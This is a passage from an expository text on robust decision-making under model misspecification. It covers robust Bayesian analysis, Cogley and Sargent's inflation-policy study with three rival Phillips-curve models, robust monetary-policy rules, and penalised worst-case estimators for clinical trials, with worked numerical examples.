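Suppose the expected losses are 10.0 for the status quo and 10.1 for vaccination, with standard deviations of 3 and 2. By the approximation above, their worst expected losses are 10.0 + 3√(2C) and 10.1 + 2√(2C), which are equal at C = 0.005. For larger C, vaccination has the lower worst expected loss. Under random reweighting, the average difference stays at 0.1 in favour of the status quo. If the difference between the two losses has a roughly symmetric distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the status quo has the lower expected loss in about 69% of draws with α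 = 100 and 57% with α = 10.

Watson and Holmes describe the vaccination choice as robust to this second kind of perturbation, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. When the difference in losses is symmetric, the action with the lower expected loss comes out better in more than half the draws for any α, so the test could hardly have favoured vaccination. The size of the majority is more informative. The worst case deserves more attention if the modellers may have left out a serious complication of the disease, because the errors are then likely to be in the direction in which tilting shifts the model. If they have merely estimated many rates imprecisely, random reweighting is closer to the problem.

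### A stable loss and a stable choice

In 1994, Joseph Kadane and Cidambi Srinivasan distinguished two ways a decision can be stable when the model changes slightly. The choice is stable if the best action stays the same, and the loss is stable if the expected loss of the chosen action changes little.

In the first case, about the batch of parts, the best rule can stay the same while its expected loss changes a lot. Suppose again that a bad batch adds 3 to the loss whatever the manufacturer does. If the share of bad batches rises from 10% to 20%, the best rule is still "ship if the item passes", but its expected loss nearly doubles, from 1.09 to 2.08. The manufacturer has no reason to change the rule but would need a much larger budget.

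Watson and Holmes describe the screening problem as the reverse, with a stable loss and an unstable choice, because similar schedules have almost the same expected loss, but this is not quite what their definition requires. If a tenth of women have a missed cancer, a divergence of 0.008 raises the expected loss of any of these schedules by about a third. The regret stays small, however. A planner who starts at 59 when 55 would have been better loses very little compared with one who knew the right model.

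Because the regret is small, a planner can choose any of the top six schedules based on convenience or cost. A planner who saw only that tiny perturbations change the best schedule might spend years refining the model to settle a difference of 0.0002 per woman. That difference can matter, since it amounts to 200 missed cancers for a million women, but the loss function itself is less certain than that. If one screen were as bad as 0.002 missed cancers instead of 0.001, three extra screens would have to prevent 60 missed cancers per 10,000 women rather than 30 to be worthwhile. Robert and Rousseau would also check robustness to the loss, since changing it can have the same effect as changing the prior, as it did when estimating a proportion.

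### Sets of priors

The study belongs to a tradition called robust Bayesian analysis, which accepts that nobody can state a probability distribution exactly. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective view of probability, wanted to know "what happens changing in a reasonable neighbourhood the assumed initial opinion". Goldstein (2016), in *Issues in Robustness Analysis*, describes the problem as a mismatch between what Bayesian analysis formally requires and the assessments people make. Early researchers mostly varied the prior and assumed the likelihood was correct. This work flourished in the 1980s and early 1990s, then declined when faster computers let statisticians fit more flexible models.

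A common set of priors is the ε-contamination class. The analyst states a prior π₀, then allows every distribution

(1 − ε)π₀ + εq,

where q can be any distribution in some class. In the batch example, π₀ says that 10% of batches are bad. With ε = 0.1 and no limit on q, the share of bad batches can be anything from 9% to 19%. "Ship if the item passes" is the best rule throughout this range, since it is best between about 3% and 21%, so the manufacturer need not state a more precise prior. With ε = 0.15 the range becomes 8.5% to 23.5%, and the best rule depends on the prior.

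The Γ-minimax criterion can then settle the choice by selecting the rule whose largest Bayes risk over a set of priors Γ is smallest. For shares from 8.5% to 23.5%, the largest Bayes risk is 1.72 for "ship if the item passes", 1.83 for "always reject" and 2.35 for "always ship", so the manufacturer should keep testing. The criterion gives the Bayes rule when Γ contains a single prior and Wald's minimax rule when Γ contains every prior. Sets between these extremes can represent vague information that neither the Bayes nor the minimax criterion can take into account.

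A plan made before seeing the data and a choice made afterwards agree under a single prior, but they may disagree under a set of priors. In *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, Lim (2026) gives an example in which a government considers a policy tried elsewhere. The effect in the study population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability. The effect at home, θ, may differ from it by up to 1, so θ lies between −3 and −1 or between 1 and 3. The government believes that θ averages zero. This means θ averages −t when the study effect is −2 and t when it is 2, for some unknown t between 1 and 3. Approving the policy has a loss of −θ, and rejecting it has a loss of zero.

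Suppose the study identifies the right case with probability 0.8. Before the data are seen, always approving has an expected loss of zero for every t, the same as always rejecting. After a bad result, the average effect is −0.8t + 0.2t = −0.6t, so the worst expected loss from approving is 1.8, at t = 3. After a good result, the average effect is 0.6t, so the worst expected loss is −0.6, at t = 1. The two results are equally likely, so these worst cases average 0.6, and always approving now looks worse than always rejecting. Approving only after a good result is better than either. The comparison changes because the worst case uses t = 3 after one result and t = 1 after the other, although no single prior contains both.

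Lim concludes that one should take the worst case after seeing the data only if doing so adds no beliefs absent from the original set. This condition holds if the government knows nothing about the average effect within either case, because the two averages can then vary separately. It fails if a belief such as "θ averages zero" links the two averages. Watson and Holmes build their neighbourhoods around the posterior, so their method resembles taking the worst case after seeing the data. A planner who promises in advance how a trial's results will determine the schedule should care about staying consistent with that plan, but one who already has the data and makes a single choice may not.

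### How large should C be?

The results of the tilting method depend on C, and people have little intuition for divergences. In 1989 the statistician Robert McCulloch suggested translating them into coin tosses. For several values of C, the table gives the coin whose divergence from a fair one is C, and the highest probability an event can reach starting at 1% or 10%. Watson and Holmes equate the last three divergences with moving roughly 2%, 5% and 10% of the probability.

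| C | Chance of heads | From 1% | From 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 54.5% | 2.0% | 12.8% |
| 0.008 | 56.3% | 2.5% | 14.0% |
| 0.08 | 70% | 7.1% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 87% | 16% | 39% |

A model error that doubles the chance of a rare event can have the same divergence as mistaking a 54.5% coin for a fair one, which seems a minor error. So translating the divergence into a coin's bias helps only if the planner can judge which errors with that divergence are plausible for the disease model, and making that judgment was the original problem.

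The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent instead limit C to distributions that the available data could not easily tell apart from the model. One could correctly tell a 1% rate from a 2% rate about 91% of the time with data on 1,000 women, but closer to 70% of the time with data on 200. This approach bases C on evidence, but it does not cover how future patients may differ from those in the data. Watson and Holmes add their own cap, the divergence at which 1% of the simulated outcomes carry 99% of the weight. This cap is at least 4.5, over 500 times the smallest value they plot, so it rules out very little. They regard the choice of C as an open problem.

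The method can mislead when the data set is large. Robert and Rousseau consider squared-error loss and an approximately normal posterior with a small variance. A fixed C then allows only distributions that are nearly as concentrated as the posterior. In the bus survey, if we assumed that non-responders resemble responders, 10,000 answers would give a posterior for mean satisfaction with a standard deviation of at most 0.005. With C = 0.1, the worst typical error for the posterior mean is about 0.007. But the non-responders could easily make the estimate wrong by 0.1, and moving the centre of the posterior that far requires a divergence of about 200. The small neighbourhood therefore makes the estimate look more robust than the survey justifies. The screening study is less exposed to this problem because its distribution covers the lives of individual women, which stay varied however much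 data there are.

Making the neighbourhood too large is no better. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that allowing for too many kinds of error may leave little of value to say about the decision. This happened with the election poll when Manski and a colleague assumed nothing about non-responders. Instead of choosing C by hand, Glad and Hjort (2016), in *Model Uncertainty First, Not Afterwards*, propose adding a layer of uncertainty while building the model and letting the data determine its size. In the screening model, this could mean allowing more general shapes for the distribution of the time from tumour to symptoms. This approach handles errors that the data can reveal, but a planner would still have to judge the rest.

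In some problems, the size of the permitted error does not matter. Adusumilli (2026), in *You've Got to Be Efficient*, allows every prior and also lets the likelihood be wrong by a limited average divergence. This gives a minimax problem with an exponentially tilted loss. For estimating a quantity and for choosing between two treatments, the best rule in large samples is the same for every limit, including zero. This kind of error therefore gives a hospital no reason to replace the success rule with a stricter test. The result relies on both the permitted errors and the losses being symmetric around the assumed model. Screening lacks that symmetry because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary screen.

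### What a wrong model learns from data

The neighbourhoods above start from a posterior that the analyst has already computed. If the likelihood is wrong, that posterior may have the wrong width or centre. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review by Jewson (2026), explains that as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the parameter value whose distribution has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true process. More data reduce the influence of the prior without correcting the error in the likelihood.

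Whether a wrong model matters depends on the loss. Suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, and an analyst fits a normal distribution. With enough data, the fitted mean is right, so it is the best prediction of a waiting time under squared error. Under absolute error, the best prediction is the median. The normal model puts the median at one hour, but the true median is 0.69 hours, so the expected loss rises from 0.69 to 0.74. Grünwald (2016), in *Contextuality of Misspecification and Data-Dependent Losses*, explains that the normal model suits squared error because, with a fixed variance, reducing the divergence from the truth is the same as reducing the expected squared error. This equivalence does not hold for absolute error.

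A wrong likelihood can also make the posterior too narrow. Suppose clinics' yearly cancer counts have four times the variance that a Poisson model implies. In large samples, the posterior for the average count is centred correctly, but its standard deviation is half what it should be, and a 95% interval contains the true value only about 67% of the time. One remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power w below 1, as in the robust design for experiments. Here w = 1/4 restores the right width. Jewson notes that researchers have proposed several ways to choose w, and that a single value cannot in general correct the intervals for all parameters. Using a power w also does not move the posterior's centre in large samples, so it would not help the analyst who needs the median waiting time.

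A further remedy replaces the likelihood with a loss. Jewson describes the ordinary posterior as the distribution q that minimises

E_q[−log p(y | θ)] + KL(q, π),

where π is now the prior. The solution is proportional to the prior times exp(log p(y | θ)), which is Bayes' theorem. Replacing −log p(y | θ) by another loss ℓ(y, θ) gives a distribution proportional to π(θ) exp(−ℓ(y, θ)). With the sum of absolute errors as ℓ, the analyst learns about the median waiting time without specifying the distribution of waiting times at all.

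This is the tilting formula with a minus sign, and Watson and Holmes present it as the best case within a neighbourhood of the prior. Grünwald objects that they do not explain why someone worried about errors should switch from the worst case to the best. He also sees no point in a worst case for losses on data already observed, since those data are not uncertain. He thinks the minus sign makes sense simply because parameter values that have predicted well, by the loss that matters, will tend to predict well again. He considers the worst-case version reasonable for losses that depend only on unknown quantities, as in the vaccination example.

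## Setting inflation policy with three rival models: when an unlikely model decides

The screening planner had one model and worried that it was slightly wrong. A central bank may instead have several models, each with serious supporters, that disagree about what its policy would do. It can give each model a probability, use those probabilities to average each policy's loss across the models, and choose the policy with the lowest average. Cogley and Sargent (2004), in *The Conquest of U.S. Inflation*, calculate what this procedure would have recommended to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in every quarter from 1960 to 2002. By 1975, a bank following the procedure would have been almost certain of a model in which zero inflation is the best policy, yet it would have chosen high inflation.

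They wanted to explain why inflation stayed high until the early 1980s, years after there was strong evidence against a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In 1960 the economists Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow had suggested that a government could get lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, but by the early 1970s both were rising.

### The three models and their probabilities

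Each model is a version of the Phillips curve, an equation linking inflation to unemployment. In all three, the bank picks a planned inflation rate x, and actual inflation y equals x plus a random error.

| Model | Effect of higher planned inflation on unemployment u |
|---|---|
| Samuelson-Solow | Can lower it permanently |
| Solow-Tobin | Can lower it for a while, but not permanently |
| Lucas-Sargent | None, because only unexpected inflation, y − x, affects it |

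In the Lucas-Sargent model, planned inflation does harm and brings no benefit, so the model always recommends zero. Cogley and Sargent call the other two Keynesian. The loss is

E Σ_j β^j (u²_{t+j} + 16 y²_{t+j}),

where j counts quarters into the future and β is 0.99, which discounts future losses by 4% a year. Inflation enters as a quarterly rate, so the factor of 16 gives a point of annual inflation the same weight as a point of unemployment.

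The bank estimates its starting equations from data for 1948 to 1959. It gives the Samuelson-Solow model a probability of 98% and the other two models 1% each, because nobody had yet proposed those two. Every quarter it observes inflation and unemployment and re-estimates the three equations. It also updates the probability α_i of each model i by Bayes' theorem, using the density p_i that the model gave the new observation. It then finds the policy with the lowest average loss, treating the latest estimates as exact and assuming it will follow the policy forever.

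The probability of the Samuelson-Solow model stays close to 1 throughout the 1960s and falls almost to zero in the first half of the 1970s. The probability of the Lucas-Sargent model rises from almost zero in the late 1960s to about 0.5 by 1973 and almost 1 by 1975. From the early 1980s, the Lucas-Sargent and Solow-Tobin models are the two most probable.

These probabilities are weakened by their use of densities that are not comparable. In the formulas of Cogley and Sargent, p_i is a density for inflation given unemployment in the Keynesian models, but a density for unemployment given inflation in the Lucas-Sargent model. A density depends on the units of the quantity it describes, so recording inflation per year rather than per quarter would divide the Keynesian densities by four at every observation and leave the Lucas-Sargent density unchanged. Over five years, that alone would multiply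 the odds in favour of the Lucas-Sargent model by about a trillion. However, the recommended policy hardly depends on the probabilities. Raising the starting probability of the Solow-Tobin model from 1% to 60% makes almost no difference to it.

### An infinite loss with a small probability

The policy changes little with the models' probabilities because zero inflation makes the Keynesian models unstable. Suppose unemployment's distance from its target grows by a factor g each quarter under some policy. The discounted loss j quarters ahead is then proportional to (βg²)^j, and these losses have a finite sum only if βg² is below 1, which here means g is below about 1.005. In the mid-1970s the largest growth factor under zero inflation was about 1.2. The Solow-Tobin model was unstable under zero inflation until 1976, and the Samuelson-Solow model was unstable for most of 1975 to 1985.

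If a policy makes a model unstable, its expected loss under that model is infinite. Its average loss over the models is then infinite too, even if that model has only a tiny positive probability. The bank must therefore choose among policies that keep all three models stable, and the models' probabilities affect only that choice. The bank's policy follows the Solow-Tobin recommendation before 1975 and the Samuelson-Solow one after 1977. At the end of 1975 it plans to lower inflation only from 7.75% to 6.25% over two years, and at the end of 1979 from 9.75% to 6.25%. Yet its unemployment forecast is almost the same as that of the Lucas-Sargent model, which it expects to be right.

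A small example with finite losses has the same effect. The percentages are the probabilities of the models.

| Policy | Samuelson-Solow (1%) | Solow-Tobin (1%) | Lucas-Sargent (98%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero inflation at once | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 11.98 |
| Gradual reduction | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5.10 |

A bank that relied on the most probable model would choose zero inflation at once. The gradual policy has the lower average loss across the three models, and also the lower maximum loss, which makes it the minimax choice. If the probability of each Keynesian model falls below about 0.37%, zero inflation has the lower average loss, but the minimax choice stays the same. If the loss of 1,000 were infinite, the choice based on average loss would never change either, which is why Cogley and Sargent's bank behaves so much like a minimax one.

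If the loss were 300, zero inflation would have an average loss of 4.98 and the bank should choose it. So the decision depends on how bad the disaster would be under a model the bank thinks is almost certainly wrong. An infinite loss is hard to take literally. With a growth factor of 1.2, one extra point of unemployment becomes more than 100 points within seven years, which is impossible. The bank also assumes that it will never abandon the policy, although it reconsiders every quarter.

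Cogley and Sargent check whether discounting the future more heavily would help. Discount rates of up to 20% a year change little, except briefly in 1975 and 1976, when zero inflation becomes more attractive. It would take a rate of about 45% a quarter to remove all the infinite losses. The Keynesian models also predict unemployment as high as in the Great Depression within two years of a switch to zero inflation, so a bank with a more realistic loss function might still have hesitated. But the probabilities, which depend on the units, would then matter.

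Another remedy is to drop any model whose probability falls below a threshold, but the decision then depends on the threshold chosen. In the example, any threshold between 1% and 98% leaves only the Lucas-Sargent model, so the bank stops inflation at once.

An unlikely model can have a large influence without an infinite or even an especially high loss. Suppose that model i recommends inflation of x_i and that its loss rises by k_i(x − x_i)² when the bank chooses x instead. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

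x = Σ_i α_i k_i x_i / Σ_i α_i k_i.

The best choice is an average of the inflation rates that are best under each model, weighted by the model's probability times k_i, the rate at which its loss rises. Suppose the best rate is zero under a model with a probability of 98% and k = 1, and 8% under a model with a probability of 2% and k = 1,000. The best choice is then 7.6%. Weighting by probability alone would give 0.16%.

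### Why the Keynesian models predicted a disaster

In late 1975, the estimated cost of lowering inflation by one point for two years was 58% of a year's output in the Samuelson-Solow model and 25% in the Solow-Tobin model. The economist Arthur Okun put it at only about 10% of a year's output per point, and in 1978 he called the cost of fighting inflation through recession "absurd".

These estimates depend on which variable is on the left of the equation. The bank regresses inflation on unemployment in the Keynesian models. When Cogley and Sargent regress unemployment on inflation instead, the estimated output loss falls to within 1% of a year's output in both. Suppose that inflation and unemployment vary by the same amount and have a correlation of −0.2. Both regressions then have a slope of −0.2, but the first suggests that lowering inflation by one point takes five more points of unemployment,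 while the second suggests only a fifth of a point. As the correlation approached zero in the early 1970s, the two estimates moved further apart. The reversed equations fitted the data about as well, so the worst case came partly from a choice between equations that the data did not settle.

### Interest-rate rules that work tolerably in several models

Averaging does not always favour the most alarming model. *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models* (Levin and Williams, 2003) looks for a rule that works acceptably in three other models of the US economy. In the forward-looking model, people set prices and spend according to what they expect. In the backward-looking model, inflation and output depend only on the past. The third model combines the two.

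The loss is the variance of inflation, plus λ times the variance of the output gap (the difference between output and its sustainable level), plus φ times the variance of changes in the interest rate. Each rule sets the interest rate using the previous rate, inflation over the past year and the output gap. The table uses λ = 1 and φ = 0.5 and shows how far each rule's loss exceeds the lowest attainable loss in each model. The fourth rule minimises the average loss across the models, with equal weight on each.

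| Rule | Forward-looking | Mixed | Backward-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the forward-looking model | 4% | 48% | Infinite |
| Best for the mixed model | 24% | 10% | 581% |
| Best for the backward-looking model | 50% | 32% | 1% |
| Lowest average loss | 26% | 15% | 12% |
| Minimax | 27% | 10% | 89% |

The actual loss in the 1970s was about 125% higher than in the 1990s, so Levin and Williams consider an excess of 25% or even 50% satisfactory. The averaging rule meets that standard in all three models, and its excess is between 5% and 52% in five further models that were not used to choose it.

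The rule for the forward-looking model fails in other models because it depends heavily on past interest rates. This works if people anticipate rate changes and adjust at once, but it makes the economy unstable in the backward-looking model. Levin and Williams call a model fault-tolerant if its loss rises slowly as the rule moves away from the best one, meaning k_i in the formula above is small. A good compromise exists when the same rules keep the loss near its minimum in every model. There are no such rules if the bank gives output no weight (λ = 0), and in that case, with φ = 0.5, the averaging rule's excess is between 38% and 127%.

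The minimax rule does badly in the backward-looking model for the reason Savage complained about. The loss in the mixed model is at least 19.5 whatever the bank does. Compared with the averaging rule, minimax lowers that loss from 22.5 to 21.5 but raises the loss in the backward-looking model from 12.7 to 21.5. The largest regret is about 3 for the averaging rule and 10 for the minimax rule.

Minimax does not always worsen average performance this much. In *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, Kuester and Wieland (2005) find only a moderate decline across four models that the European Central Bank used. They also work out which prior would justify the minimax policy, and it gives heavy weight to one of the four models.

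### Hansen and Sargent's approach and Sims's objection

A bank may distrust its model but have no rival to compare it with. In *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, Hansen and Sargent (2001) start from a single model in which next quarter's economy depends on the present one, on policy and on random shocks. An imagined opponent can shift the mean of each shock by an amount v, which may depend on past events. For a shock with variance 1, the shifted distribution has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of v²/2 from the original. The opponent picks v to raise the loss but incurs a penalty of θ for each unit of divergence, and the bank chooses the policy that does best against this opponent. An infinite θ gives the ordinary optimal policy, and a smaller θ gives more protection against errors in the model. As in the screening study, the worst case tilts the model towards outcomes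 with high losses.

Hansen and Sargent choose θ using the same detectability test that set the limit C in the previous section. In one example with 147 observations, a statistical test would confuse the worst case with the original model 25% of the time, so they consider it reasonable for a bank to guard against that case. If the opponent shifted every shock by the same amount, a shift of about 0.11 standard deviations would produce that error rate. A shift this small can still do harm if it pushes the economy in the same direction for years, so in this example the robust policy changes interest rates more aggressively.

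Robust policies are not always more aggressive. In *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, Barlevy (2010) gives a simple case in which a bank does not know whether its instrument will raise or lower the variable it wants to control. Any action could then make matters worse, so the minimax policy is to do nothing.

Sims raises two main objections to using such methods for monetary policy in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001). One is that minimax can violate the sure-thing principle, which says that someone who would prefer an action whether or not an event happens should also prefer it before knowing. Suppose that an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone who guards against the worst mixture bets on red rather than black, because red loses with probability 2/3 and black might be certain to lose. But the same person bets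 on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow", because the first loses with probability 1/3 and the second might lose with probability 2/3. The second pair of bets only adds yellow to both bets in the first pair, so under the sure-thing principle the person should still favour red over black. Sims points out that people with such preferences can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

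Many people choose this way, and Hansen and Sargent cite experiments of this kind to support their approach. Sims thinks this may justify using minimax to describe behaviour, but not to advise a central bank. He would use minimax to find a prior that the bank might not have thought of, and then ask whether anyone believes that prior.

Sims also objects that the applications guard against small errors in a model's coefficients but take the important matters for granted. He would worry more about whether inflation has lasting effects on output and whether falling prices could get out of the bank's control. Levin and Williams's results support him. Rules designed to be robust near the forward-looking model depend even more strongly on past interest rates, so they too make the backward-looking model unstable. The objection applies less to Cogley and Sargent's study, because its three models differ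 on the kind of thing Sims considers important.

Hansen and Sargent defend their approach in a paper from January 2001, a few months before Sims's article appeared, without answering him directly. They argue that a decision-maker who doubts a model may be unable to put one probability distribution on the ways it could be wrong. Barlevy later gives critics a similar answer, arguing that a bank without probabilities cannot dismiss the worst case as unlikely. He considers obeying the sure-thing principle a matter of taste, but admits that the same is true of the axioms behind minimax. This defence is weak for a bank that can assign probabilities to its models, as the one in Cogley and Sargent's study does. Such a bank may still doubt the probabilities as well as the models. In *Robustness and US monetary policy experimentation*, Sargent, Colacito and colleagues (2008) treat these doubts separately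 and find that they affect policy differently.

### Recommended and actual inflation

The inflation rate that Cogley and Sargent's bank recommends broadly follows actual inflation, rising in the 1960s and coming down after the 1970s, but during the 1970s it is often higher and much more erratic. It jumps in 1975, when both Keynesian models are unstable under zero inflation and only an extreme policy can stabilise both. Cogley and Sargent defend the jump by noting that British inflation reached 32% at about that time, but American inflation came nowhere near that level. A few quarters later both models briefly become stable, and the recommendation drops almost to zero for a single quarter, which is not how any central bank behaves.

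The timing of the fall is also a problem. Actual inflation dropped sharply in the early 1980s, but zero inflation did not have a finite expected loss in both Keynesian models until 1985. The bank could have recommended lower inflation before it considered zero safe, but the fall cannot have started because the danger disappeared.

We should expect some agreement between the two series, because the bank bases each recommendation on actual inflation in earlier quarters. The comparison shows that a bank could have known the evidence for the Lucas-Sargent model and still had a reason to keep inflation high, but not that the Federal Reserve reasoned this way. Other economists blame the chairman's motives for the high inflation, or a failure to notice that the natural rate of unemployment had risen. Cogley and Sargent think there is some truth in these explanations.

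A simpler possibility is that policymakers believed the Keynesian models. Cogley and Sargent quote a 1978 collection of essays by leading policy economists, all of whom gave such models a high probability. A bank that believed the Samuelson-Solow model would have chosen nearly the same inflation after 1977 as one that only feared it might be true, so we cannot use the inflation record to determine which was the case.

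Forecasts might show whether policymakers believed the pessimistic model, since only someone who believed it would expect lower inflation to cause mass unemployment. But Ellison and Sargent (2009), in *A defence of the FOMC*, argue that the forecasts of the Federal Reserve's policy committee describe a worst case that it wants to guard against. If they are right, a pessimistic forecast from the committee is no evidence that its members believed a pessimistic model.

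## Estimating a treatment effect when the trial may have gone wrong: comparing estimators under misspecification

Unlike a central bank that has three models to compare, the analyst of a clinical trial usually has only one, taken from the trial's protocol, and worries that the trial departed from it in ways that are hard to specify. Staff may have ignored the random assignment, or the patients who enrolled may differ from those who will later get the treatment. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, ask which estimator suits such an analyst.

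### Two estimators of the same effect

Their running example is a trial with yes-or-no outcomes, in which a fair coin decides whether each of n patients gets the new treatment. In the population the researcher cares about, the success rate is μ₁ with the treatment and μ₀ without it. The researcher estimates the effect, μ₁ − μ₀, and the loss is the squared error of that estimate.

The obvious estimator is the difference in means, the success rate among treated patients minus the rate among the others. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator uses the known odds of the coin instead of the actual size of each arm. With D_i = 1 for a treated patient, D_i = 0 for an untreated one and Y_i = 1 for a success, it is

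(1/n) Σ_i 2(2D_i − 1)Y_i.

This is the number of successes among treated patients minus the number among the others, divided by n/2, the expected size of each arm.

Suppose the true success rates are μ₀ = 0.6 without the treatment and μ₁ = 0.7 with it, and n = 400. The mean squared error of the difference in means is about 0.6 × 0.4/200 + 0.7 × 0.3/200 = 0.0023. For the Horvitz-Thompson estimator it is 0.0065, because chance differences in the size of the arms add to the error. If the coin puts 210 patients in the treatment arm and both arms have exactly their expected success rates, the difference in means is 0.10 but the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is 2(147 − 114)/400 = 0.165. In general, the extra variance is (μ₀ + μ₁)²/n, so counting failures instead of successes reduces the Horvitz-Thompson estimator's mean squared error to 0.0035.

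The table adds three ways in which the trial could go wrong.

| What happened | Difference in means | Horvitz-Thompson |
|---|---|---|
| The trial followed the protocol | 0.0023 | 0.0065 |
| Each patient had a 55% chance of treatment | 0.0023 | 0.0233 |
| The effect is 0.04 in the target population | 0.0059 | 0.0101 |
| Staff treated sicker patients more often | 0.0087 | 0.0129 |

With a 55% chance of treatment, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate averages 2(0.55 × 0.7 − 0.45 × 0.6) = 0.23, a bias of 0.13, while the difference in means stays nearly unbiased. A test at the 5% level would fail to detect that the coin was unfair about half the time.

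The third row follows an example from Adusumilli, in which a regulator must decide about a drug for the whole United States after a trial held only in Pennsylvania. If the success rates are 0.6 and 0.7 in Pennsylvania but 0.6 and 0.64 nationally, both estimates of the treatment effect are 0.06 too high on average. Enrolling more Pennsylvanians would not remove this bias, and the regulator could not detect it from the data.

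In the last row, the healthier half of the patients have a success rate of 0.8 without treatment and 0.9 with it, and the sicker half have rates of 0.4 and 0.5. Staff treat 40% of the healthier half and 60% of the sicker half, so both estimates average 0.02 instead of the true 0.10. Half of all patients still get the treatment, so checking the sizes of the arms would not reveal the problem.

### Worst-case loss minus a penalty

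The difference in means has the lower loss in every row, but the table covers only three failures. For a general comparison, Andrews and colleagues let the data follow any distribution P, and subtract a penalty c_θ(P) that is larger for less plausible distributions. The value of an estimator δ is

V(δ) = max_θ max_P {E_P[L(δ, θ)] − c_θ(P)},

where θ stands for the two success rates. The penalty is zero for the distribution that the model implies. An estimator with a low value comes with a guarantee, because its expected loss under any P is at most V(δ) + c_θ(P). The guarantee gets weaker as P becomes less plausible.

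The shape of the penalty is up to the researcher, and Andrews and colleagues describe three.

A **hard constraint** sets the penalty to zero for every distribution in a chosen set and to infinity for all others. Suppose two teams run the trial, each with half the patients, and the researcher trusts only team 1. The set then contains every distribution in which team 1's data follow the model, whatever team 2 did. If team 2 invented its results, recording a failure for every treated patient and a success for every untreated patient, the difference in means over both teams would be about −0.45.

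The axiom behind this form is certainty independence, from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 work. Suppose a chance device will, with some fixed probability, replace the researcher's estimate with one whose expected loss is a known constant. The axiom requires that this possibility never change which of two estimators the researcher prefers.

**A Kullback-Leibler penalty.** The penalty is λ times the divergence of P from the model's distribution, as in Hansen and Sargent's work on monetary policy. A small λ expresses a strong fear of misspecification. For 400 patients, the divergence of a 55% coin from a fair one is about 2.0. With λ = 0.004 the penalty is 0.008, and the biased coin still raises the Horvitz-Thompson estimator's penalised loss from 0.0065 to 0.0153. With λ = 0.02 the penalty is 0.04, which exceeds the estimator's entire loss under the biased coin, so the bias does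 not affect the comparison.

Tomasz Strzalecki showed in 2011 that the sure-thing principle leads to this penalty, given some technical conditions and one more axiom that makes λ the same for every θ. If the researcher in the trial first tests whether the coin was fair, the principle requires that the choice between the two estimators after a passed test not depend on what the researcher would have done after a failed one. The penalty therefore answers Sims's objection to minimax for any fixed θ, but V(δ) still takes the worst case over θ, so he could raise the same objection to that step.

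The two axioms conflict. If an estimate has a normal error with variance v under the model, its penalised worst case is

−(λ/2) log(1 − 2v/λ)

for λ above 2v, and it has no finite limit otherwise. With λ = 0.02, this is 0.00255 for the difference in means, so the researcher would rather accept a constant loss of 0.0024. But if there is a 75% chance that the device will replace either choice, the stakes are a quarter of the size, which has the same effect as multiplying λ by four. The figure becomes 0.00232, and the researcher now prefers the difference in means. Certainty independence forbids such a reversal.

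The researcher can also **combine the constraint and the penalty**, ruling out some distributions and applying the Kullback-Leibler penalty to the rest. This suits someone who trusts team 1 and thinks team 2 probably did its job. The new axiom behind this criterion, indirect Pareto, involves two hypothetical advisers, one who uses only the constraint and one who uses only the penalty. The researcher prefers an uncertain loss to a constant one exactly when both losses can be divided between the advisers so that each prefers their share of the uncertain loss to their share of the constant one. Few researchers will have an opinion about such divisions, so the axiom is more useful for describing the criterion than for justifying it.

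### Why maximum likelihood survives the penalty

Under the model, the difference in means is the maximum likelihood estimate of the effect, the value that makes the observed data most probable. With the Kullback-Leibler penalty alone and squared-error loss, Andrews and colleagues find that maximum likelihood is optimal in large samples for every λ. This agrees with Adusumilli's independent result, which covers a wider range of symmetric losses. (Andrews and colleagues use the classical version of the large-sample criterion, the one that Li advises against.)

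The reason is that, by the tilting formula from the screening study, taking the worst case with this penalty ranks estimators in the same way as trusting the model and replacing the loss L by exp(L/λ). The new loss gives large errors far more weight, but it is still symmetric and increases with the size of the error. In large samples the problem resembles estimating a normal mean, where maximum likelihood is best for every loss of that kind. For the two estimators in the trial, the formula above always ranks the one with the smaller variance first. With λ = 0.02, it gives 0.0026 for the difference in means and 0.0104 for Horvitz-Thompson.

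Adusumilli describes the result as holding for any degree of misspecification, which sounds stronger than it is. The penalty applies to the divergence of the whole data set, which for n independent patients is n times the divergence per patient. A divergence of 2.0 allows a 55% coin with 400 patients but only a 50.5% coin with 40,000. Similarly, if a divergence allows the effects in Pennsylvania and the country to differ by 0.06 with 400 patients, it allows them to differ by only about 0.006 with 40,000. But the real gap doesn't depend on how many Pennsylvanians enrolled. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion ends up concentrating on failures that shrink as the sample grows.

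An alternative is to limit the gap directly, as Dominitz and Manski did for people who refuse to answer surveys. Adusumilli objects that such a limit is hard to choose and may protect too much at some success rates and too little at others. The objection is reasonable, but a doctor can form an opinion about a gap of six percentage points, and nobody can do that for a divergence of 1.6. In this example, both approaches lead to the same choice of estimator, because the gap adds the same bias to each estimator.

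Whether the loss is symmetric matters more. If underestimating the effect is five times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount, the best report without the penalty is the 5/6 quantile, about 0.97 standard errors above the maximum likelihood estimate. If λ equals the loss from an underestimate of one standard error, the penalty raises this to about 1.14 standard errors. Adusumilli's own example is a loss that grows exponentially on one side. The penalised worst case is then infinite unless the researcher caps the loss, and the best estimate depends on the cap as well as on λ.

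### Huber's contaminated normal

Andrews and colleagues trace criteria based on a constraint back to the statistician Peter Huber, who in 1964 studied measurements that mostly follow a normal distribution but include some gross errors. Yes-or-no outcomes have no outliers, but a trial that measures blood pressure can easily produce a few. Huber supposed that each measurement comes from the distribution

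F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH,

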